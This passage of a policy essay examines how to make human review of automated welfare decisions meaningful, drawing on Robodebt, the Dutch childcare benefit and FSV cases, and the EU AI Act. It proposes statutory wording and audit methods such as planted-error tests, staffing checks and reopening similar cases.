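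| Software replaces a judgment the law requires | No full automation where there is discretion | Germany's section 35a | Doesn't cover bad fact-finding or a token signature |
| Unusual cases pass through as routine | Automate only cases assessed beforehand as needing no individual consideration | Finland's 2023 rules | The agency has to foresee what is unusual |
| Nobody examines the system as a whole | A public register and audits by the Ombudsman | Chaney's bill | Not law, and unlikely to gain government support |

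### Rewriting "a human shall review the decision"

Almost every official in this history could have complied with a clause that read "a human shall review the decision". A version for a benefits law that would be harder to satisfy with a signature might read:

1. Before an agency refuses, reduces, suspends or reclaims a benefit on the basis of an automated result, an official must decide the case. This applies to every kind of software.
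2. The official must know how the system reaches its results and which relevant facts it leaves out.
3. The official must examine the evidence behind the result and anything the person has said about it, and must seek further evidence if the outcome could depend on it.
4. The official may reach any decision the law allows, and the agency must carry it out even if the software can't.
5. The agency must give officials enough time for this work, must not reward or penalise them for how often they agree with the system, and must ask for the same reasons whether they accept or reject a result.
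6. If an official reports an error that may affect other people, a named senior official must, within ten working days, either pause the affected decisions or publish reasons for continuing.
7. If the agency can't show that an official did what this section requires, the law treats the decision as fully automated.

"Decide" replaces "review" because a reviewer can start from the system's answer and look for reasons to keep it, while someone who has to decide is responsible for the outcome. Involving the official before the decision is issued protects people who would never appeal. The clause covers only decisions that go against the claimant, so a computer can still approve straightforward claims by itself. Because it refers to every kind of software, it would cover Robodebt, which an AI law would not. Systems that only select people for investigation, as SyRI did, would need a separate clause.

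The duty to know what the system leaves out is narrower than a general requirement of competence, and easier to train for. In the March example, officials would need to know that the system counts wages by payment date. Under the duty to seek further evidence, an official who sees one unusually large payment to a shift worker would have to ask about it rather than just recheck the payroll total, a point California's wording leaves open.

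Letting the official reach "any decision the law allows" avoids a limit like "clearly incorrect". Requiring the agency to carry out the decision addresses the problem reported in Australia, where software might have kept sending cancellations that the head of the department had paused. This part would not have helped the Dutch mother who was €100 short, because the courts read the law as allowing no milder decision.

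"Enough time" is deliberately vague because some files take five minutes and others take a day. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but agencies would probably treat it as the normal allowance. Explicit quotas for agreement are probably rare, so the ban on rewarding agreement matters more for agencies that count closed files in a way that rewards agreeing with the system. A regulator would have to interpret the ban as covering that practice. Requiring reviewers to justify accepting the system's output as fully as rejecting it would remove the imbalance that Privacy International found in the Home Office's tool.

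The duty to respond to reported errors partly answers Carney's complaint. Colleen Taylor's email about Robodebt would have triggered a ten-day deadline. The senior official could still have continued, but would have had to defend that decision publicly and under their own name. The last paragraph gives the agency a reason to keep proof of human review, much as the Amsterdam court did when Uber couldn't show what its employees had checked. That paragraph works only where the law attaches real consequences to fully automated decisions.

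Following these rules costs money because it takes more staff. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, 20,000 of them refusals, and an official works 1,500 hours a year on cases. A clerk who confirms each refusal in 48 seconds needs 267 hours, less than a fifth of one official's year. If a proper decision takes 30 minutes on average, the agency needs nearly seven officials for the refusals alone. It would need about 33 to cover all 100,000 decisions. That difference is the main argument for letting the computer approve routine claims.

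Delay can hurt the people the clause is meant to protect. If the woman's employer takes two weeks to return a call and the agency withholds her March benefit until then, careful review leaves her without rent money. The agency could pay her in the meantime, but it would then have to reclaim the money from claimants who turn out not to qualify, and some of them will have spent it. The agency may do better to write off small or uncertain overpayments.

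Officials with more freedom will also disagree more often. One may accept an employer's word over the phone while another insists on payslips, so two people with the same wages will get different answers. Chaney's paper rightly counts consistency among the benefits of automation, but the system in the March example consistently miscounts everyone's late wages. Shared guidance on what counts as good evidence would reduce the differences between officials, as long as the agency doesn't turn it into another fixed rule.

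## Enforcing human review: records, tests and remedies

An agency that has to prove its officials decided each case will make sure it has records of them doing so. Someone outside the agency then has to check whether the officials really considered each case, and needs the power to act if they didn't.

### What the records can show

Suppose an inspector pulls the woman's March refusal from the files. According to the log, a case handler opened it at 10:02, saw "not eligible" and a payroll total, and confirmed the refusal 48 seconds later. He gave "income over limit" as the reason, as he did for nearly every other refusal that month.

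The case handler had the file open for 48 seconds, which is too short to question an employer about a payment. The inspector could learn less from a longer time, because the case handler might have left the file open while he had lunch. His reason, "Income over limit", only repeats the system's result. It would be more convincing if it included information the system didn't have, such as the dates of her shifts.

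The inspector also needs to know what information the case handler could see, because extra time with only the payroll total would not have helped him. The inspector can check whether the case handler had the power to change a result by finding one that an official did change and tracing it through to the payment. Reading the staff manual isn't enough, because the software may not carry out the official's decision.

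Under the AI Act, deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's page on Article 26. That is short for benefit disputes, since Toeslagen took almost four months on average to settle an objection, and a parent who then went to court could easily have found the logs gone. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping a benefit system's logs longer. But the system's log may not record whether an official phoned anyone, so the agency has to record that separately.

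FSV, the Dutch tax authority's fraud register, had worse problems. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), a decision by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that when an investigation found no fraud, staff often didn't note this in the register. The next official who looked the person up would see the suspicion but not that a colleague had cleared them. Staff also regularly exported entries to separate files so that people without access to FSV could search them, and the tax authority lost track of how those people used the data.

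### From override rate to catch rate

If officials review 1,000 automated results and change 10 of them, an inspector can learn little from that override rate without some idea of how many results were wrong.

| | If 100 results were wrong | If 5 results were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Highest possible catch rate | 10% | 100% |
| Fewest correct results changed | 0 | 5 |

If 100 results were wrong, the officials missed at least 90 of them, because they changed only 10. If only 5 were wrong, the officials may have caught all of them, but they also changed at least 5 correct results. In general, the catch rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the share of results that are wrong.

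That gives an inspector a quick way to reject some claims about good oversight. If an audit finds that 10 percent of a system's results are wrong and officials change only 1 percent of the results, their review is ineffective, whatever their training material says. But changing 10 percent wouldn't prove that the review is effective, because officials might be changing the wrong ones.

### Planting known errors

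The inspector can measure the catch rate directly by adding files with known errors to the officials' queue. Suppose the officials correct 20 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 40 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit this result, runs from about 28 to 54 percent. If they caught 80 of 200, it would narrow to about 33 to 47 percent. A test with 50 errors can therefore show that an office misses many errors, but it can't reliably rank two offices that score 40 and 48 percent.

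The test must also include correct files, because an official who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Suppose the officials wrongly change 4 of 50 correct files, or 8 percent. At those rates, in an ordinary batch of 1,000 results with 100 errors, they would correct 40 of the errors but wrongly change 72 of the 900 correct results, raising the number of errors from 100 to 132.

If all 1,000 results were refusals, the officials would pay 40 people who qualify and 72 who don't. A legislature might accept that, but the agency couldn't say that review had made its decisions more accurate. The inspector shouldn't conclude too much from four mistakes, since the true rate of such mistakes could plausibly be from 3 to 19 percent. Most results in a normal caseload are correct, so small differences in this rate affect many decisions, and the test should include more correct files than wrong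 ones.

Officials may recognise the planted files and take more care with them. If they correct 20 of the 50 errors, but 10 of those were in files they recognised, they caught only 10 of the other 40, which is 25 percent rather than 40. The most careful officials could be the first to recognise the test, since in the March example only a case handler who tries to phone the invented employer will realise that something is odd.

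An inspector can reduce this problem by copying old claims whose correct outcome is known from an appeal, changing the names, and having a colleague pose as the employer if the reviewer phones to check. Alternatively, the inspector can ask independent officials to decide a random sample of real cases again without seeing the first decision. This takes longer, but reviewers have no test file to recognise, and any errors found are ones the system really made.

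Someone must also decide what counts as an error. Robodebt's department treated averaged debts as valid, so if it had written the test, it would have marked down an official who cancelled the man's $4,550 debt. The person who writes the answers should know the law and work outside the agency. The agency also has to remove planted files before they trigger a letter or a payment, and should never put errors into a real person's claim.

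### Counting the staff

An inspector can sometimes rule out meaningful review without opening any files. Suppose an agency issues 20,000 decisions a week, as many as the notices Robodebt sent at its peak, and claims that an official spends two hours on each:

20,000 × 2 hours = 40,000 hours a week

40,000 ÷ 38 hours = about 1,050 people

That assumes nobody takes leave, attends training or answers email. If officials spend 30 of their 38 hours on files, the agency needs more than 1,300 of them. An agency with 100 reviewers has at most 3,800 hours a week, which leaves 11 minutes for each decision.

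The agency might reasonably reply that most of its cases are simple, and that if 90 percent take five minutes and the rest take two hours, it needs only about 145 people. It then has to explain how it decides which cases are simple. If the software sorts the cases, the woman's claim will probably get five minutes. An agency with enough staff may still not review its cases, so staffing numbers are conclusive only when they are far too low for review to be possible.

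### People who never appeal

Agencies often have better records of appeals than of anything else in this process, but appeal figures can make a bad system look good. Suppose an agency issues 20,000 refusals and 1,000 are wrong. Only 20 people appeal, and 15 win. The agency can report that appeals overturned fewer than one refusal in a thousand. It could also report that 75 percent of appeals succeeded, which would make the system look much worse. Neither figure shows that 985 wrong refusals remain.

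Carney uses the concept of administrative burden to explain why people don't get what they are entitled to. The burden includes the effort of learning about a programme and complying with its rules, and the psychological strain of dealing with it. It tends to fall hardest on people with the fewest resources. Carney notes that researchers have shown this for Australian social security but not yet for access to appeals. It seems likely to hold for appeals too, since people who struggled with the claim form would then have to write a legal objection.

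The Dutch parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service recommended higher fees for legal-aid lawyers, looser criteria for subsidised legal aid and a nationwide network to help people with such problems. These measures would help people who suspect a mistake and can't fight it alone, but they wouldn't help the woman if she assumes the computer got her income right.

The agency can find errors like hers by checking decisions that nobody challenged. If independent officials re-examined 200 randomly chosen refusals and found 10 wrong, that 5 percent error rate would suggest about 1,000 wrong refusals among the 20,000, with a plausible range of roughly 550 to 1,800. This rough estimate would be far more useful than the number of successful appeals, which was 15.

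### Who can act

| Body | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Investigate, order changes, ban data processing and, where national law allows, fine | Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions |
| AI Act market surveillance authority | Enforce the duties of providers and deployers | Covers AI systems only; duties for benefit systems start in December 2027 |
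| Fundamental rights body | Obtain documents and ask for technical tests | Depends on the market surveillance authority and on its own national powers |
| Ombudsman | Investigate a whole programme and publish findings | Usually can't force the agency to change |
| Court | Overturn decisions and give binding rulings | Someone has to sue, and the case may take years |

Member states and the European Commission share enforcement of the AI Act (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). A benefits agency will mostly deal with national authorities, because the Commission's AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models (Digital Austria, *Artificial Intelligence*). Agencies must cooperate with the national authorities.

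Fundamental rights bodies are those that already supervise or enforce rights such as non-discrimination. Mondaq's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reports that Cyprus, for example, chose its data protection commissioner and its commissioner for administration. The original text, on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, let these bodies request AI Act documents and only required them to inform the market surveillance authority. Since this year's amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, they ask that authority for the documents, and it must get them from the provider or the agency if necessary. A small equality body no longer has to get documents from a software company itself, but it now has to wait for another regulator.

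Equality bodies that have the documents may still need help using them. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) asked for changes that would help such bodies "obtain, understand and use" them. An equality body that has never examined a risk model may need outside experts to tell what is missing.

If the documents don't settle whether someone broke the law, a fundamental rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system "through technical means". Such a test could reveal whether a model gives foreigners higher scores. It is less clear whether the test could include planting 50 errors in the officials' queue, because the Act refers to testing the AI system, not the people who check it. A regulator could argue that Article 14 makes effective oversight part of the system's design, but an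 agency that didn't want its staff tested would probably resist.

### Whether a regulator can fine a public body

The GDPR lets each member state decide whether and how far its data protection authority can fine public bodies. Dutch law allows fines on ministers of up to €20 million for the most serious breaches. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act rules out fines against public authorities. A German regulator can still order an authority to change what it does, but a German agency that ignores the rules risks less money than a Dutch one.

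The AI Act takes a similar approach. Each member state must lay down rules on "to what extent" regulators may fine public authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*). That wording seems to allow very low fines, and perhaps none. Penalties can also include warnings and non-monetary measures (Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*), so a country that exempts its agencies from fines can still let regulators use those. National rules are recent. Germany's implementing law received the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, only on 10 July 2026 (Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*).

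The argument against fining public bodies is that taxpayers pay. The money moves from one part of the state to another, and a benefits office that loses €1 million may have fewer people to answer the phone. But a fine comes with a public finding of fault, which a minister has to explain to parliament. An order to reopen cases or hire reviewers would do more for claimants, so a regulator that can choose should probably use the fine to back up such an order.

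### What the Dutch authority punished

The Dutch data protection authority has fined the minister of finance twice over the tax administration's handling of suspected fraud, for a total of €6.45 million. The first decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), concerned nationality data at Toeslagen, and the second concerned FSV.

| Decision | Violation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
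| November 2021 | Keeping data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities | €750,000 |
| November 2021 | Using nationality in the childcare risk model | €1,000,000 |
| November 2021 | Using nationality to look for organised fraud | €1,000,000 |
| April 2022 | Running FSV without a legal basis | €1,000,000 |
| April 2022 | Collecting data for unclear purposes | €750,000 |
| April 2022 | Holding incorrect and outdated data | €750,000 |
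| April 2022 | Keeping data too long | €250,000 |
| April 2022 | Inadequate security | €500,000 |
| April 2022 | Consulting the data protection officer too late | €450,000 |

None of these fines punished poor human review or a breach of Article 22. The authority came closest in its account of the harm FSV caused, which mentions that the tax administration "automatically" refused requests for personal payment plans because of a person's registration. A computer may have refused them, or staff may have done so routinely. Either way, nobody seems to have considered whether the family could pay. The authority mentioned the refusals only to show how serious the other violations were.

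The authority may have chosen violations that it could prove. It could check whether a database contained someone's second nationality, and the minister admitted the facts in both cases. To prove that thousands of officials had no actual influence on decisions, the authority would have needed the kind of records and tests that the tax administration didn't have.

Even the simpler case took more than four years. The authority received a tip about nationality data in April 2017. That July the head of the tax administration told it that Toeslagen had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Toeslagen's director corrected this only in April 2019, and the authority imposed the fines in November 2021, three years after Toeslagen removed nationality from the model. Like Australia's Ombudsman, the authority had relied on what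 officials told it, and an inspector who can search the system directly is harder to mislead.

The fines were also small for the number of people involved. FSV contained entries about more than 270,000 people, so the €3.7 million fine came to less than €14 per person. Compensation has cost the Dutch state far more. At a minimum of €30,000 each for 44,000 people, the total is over €1.3 billion, about 200 times the two fines combined.

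The parliamentary inquiry recommended giving the data protection authority a bigger budget and holding the government legally accountable when it discriminates. The authority still had the tax administration under intensified supervision in 2026, when it reassessed the administration's privacy organisation (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

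The UK's ICO recently questioned whether people were really reviewing automated decisions, but it looked only at private employers. Sweden's regulator also recently inspected automated decisions at Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, but ended the inspection without a ruling.

### Helping the person who complains

To challenge a result, a claimant needs the records behind it. The woman would need to know which payment the system used and the month in which it counted that payment, and to see the case handler's notes. People listed in FSV didn't learn that they were in it even when they asked for their data. By the time of the 2022 decision, about 200,000 of them had received a letter, but only about half of those had been told the reason. The tax administration had promised to tell people when it couldn't find a reason itself, but a right of access does little for people whose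 records never contained a reason.

Access also takes time, and a false debt can harm someone before the agency finishes its review. Suppose the man with the false $4,550 debt disputes it, and the department takes $75 from each fortnightly payment during the review. If the review takes four months, he loses about $600 before anyone confirms that he owes nothing. Suspending recovery until the review ends would prevent this. Some people who do owe money would object just to delay paying, but the agency can still collect from most of them later.

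Suspending recovery doesn't help the woman, because she has no debt. She would need the agency to keep paying her while it reconsiders the refusal, which is riskier for the agency because she may not qualify. A short deadline for the review, with payments if the agency misses it, would share that risk more fairly.

Placing the burden of proof on the agency would have made the biggest difference in Robodebt, since the department had no evidence for the debts beyond an income average. The objection is that claimants often hold the best evidence. For example, a claimant may be the only person who knows which weeks he worked for a company that has since closed. The law can require him to cooperate and answer questions without treating his failure to find a five-year-old payslip as proof of a debt.

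If the agency also has to prove that an official reviewed the case, it will produce more paperwork, and some officials will paste in reasons they never considered. A claimant with only her own file usually can't challenge those records, but an inspector with test results can, so a court could let the claimant rely on the inspector's findings. If the office caught only 20 of 50 errors planted in a test, the agency shouldn't be able to defend the refusal of her claim just by pointing out that someone checked it.

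### Reopening similar cases

When one claimant proves that the system counts late wages in the wrong month, the agency should have to find and correct other shift workers' cases without waiting for them to complain. Carney quotes a description of the UK's mechanisms for turning individual corrections into wider ones as "virtually non-existent".

When agencies don't label their decisions, it can be very hard to find out how many were reviewed. Robodebt cases had no internal tag, so when the Royal Commission wanted to know how many had reached the tribunal, the department had to inspect debt files by hand. Staff looked for unusually steady fortnightly earnings, since real earnings usually varied. Counting about 400 cases took a vast amount of staff time. Doing the same for internal reviews wasn't feasible, so nobody knows how many people lost an internal review or how many of them then gave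 up.

If each decision records which version of the rules or model produced it and which data it used, the agency can find the affected cases with a database search. In the March example, it would look for shift workers with one unusually large payment. The search would also return people who really earned that much in a month, so officials would still have to check the results. A large review is possible. Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked more than 62,000 fraud findings that people had not appealed.

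Reopening cases can also reveal that the system paid some people too much. If the agency then reclaims the money, one claimant's successful appeal could put another in debt. A fair rule would correct past decisions only when the correction benefits the claimant, and apply the right calculation to everyone from then on. This costs more, and the Dutch compensation scheme shows that a government in a hurry to make amends may pay people who weren't wronged. But an agency with good records can avoid both checking every file from scratch and accepting every claim.

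### Stopping the system

Correcting old decisions makes little sense if the system keeps making the same error in new ones. Data protection authorities can ban the processing of personal data, as Austria's did with the employment service's profiling system. The Dutch authority banned the tax administration from using citizen service numbers in VAT identification numbers, effective January 2020.

Stopping a system that only raises debts is fairly safe for claimants, but if the system also pays benefits, stopping it could leave thousands of people without money. An agency that has dismissed its experienced staff may have no other way to pay claimants. The UK government successfully used what Carney calls a "too big to fail" argument against changing how Universal Credit treats irregular wages. An agency could avoid much of this difficulty by building in a way to stop refusals and debts while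 payments continue.

A regulator also needs to decide when a paused system may restart. Some paused parts of Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework were due to restart from 26 October 2026. Before a restart, a regulator could require the officials who will make the decisions to catch a reasonable share of planted errors. This would be better evidence of effective review than a new staff manual.

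An investigation should continue after the system is switched off. In Sweden it ended at that point, and when that happens, people whom the model wrongly flagged get no ruling they can use. The records must also be kept, but privacy law can require an agency to delete them, as it did with the SyRI data from Capelle. An order to stop using a system should therefore specify which records the agency must keep for reopening cases, who may see them and when it must delete them.
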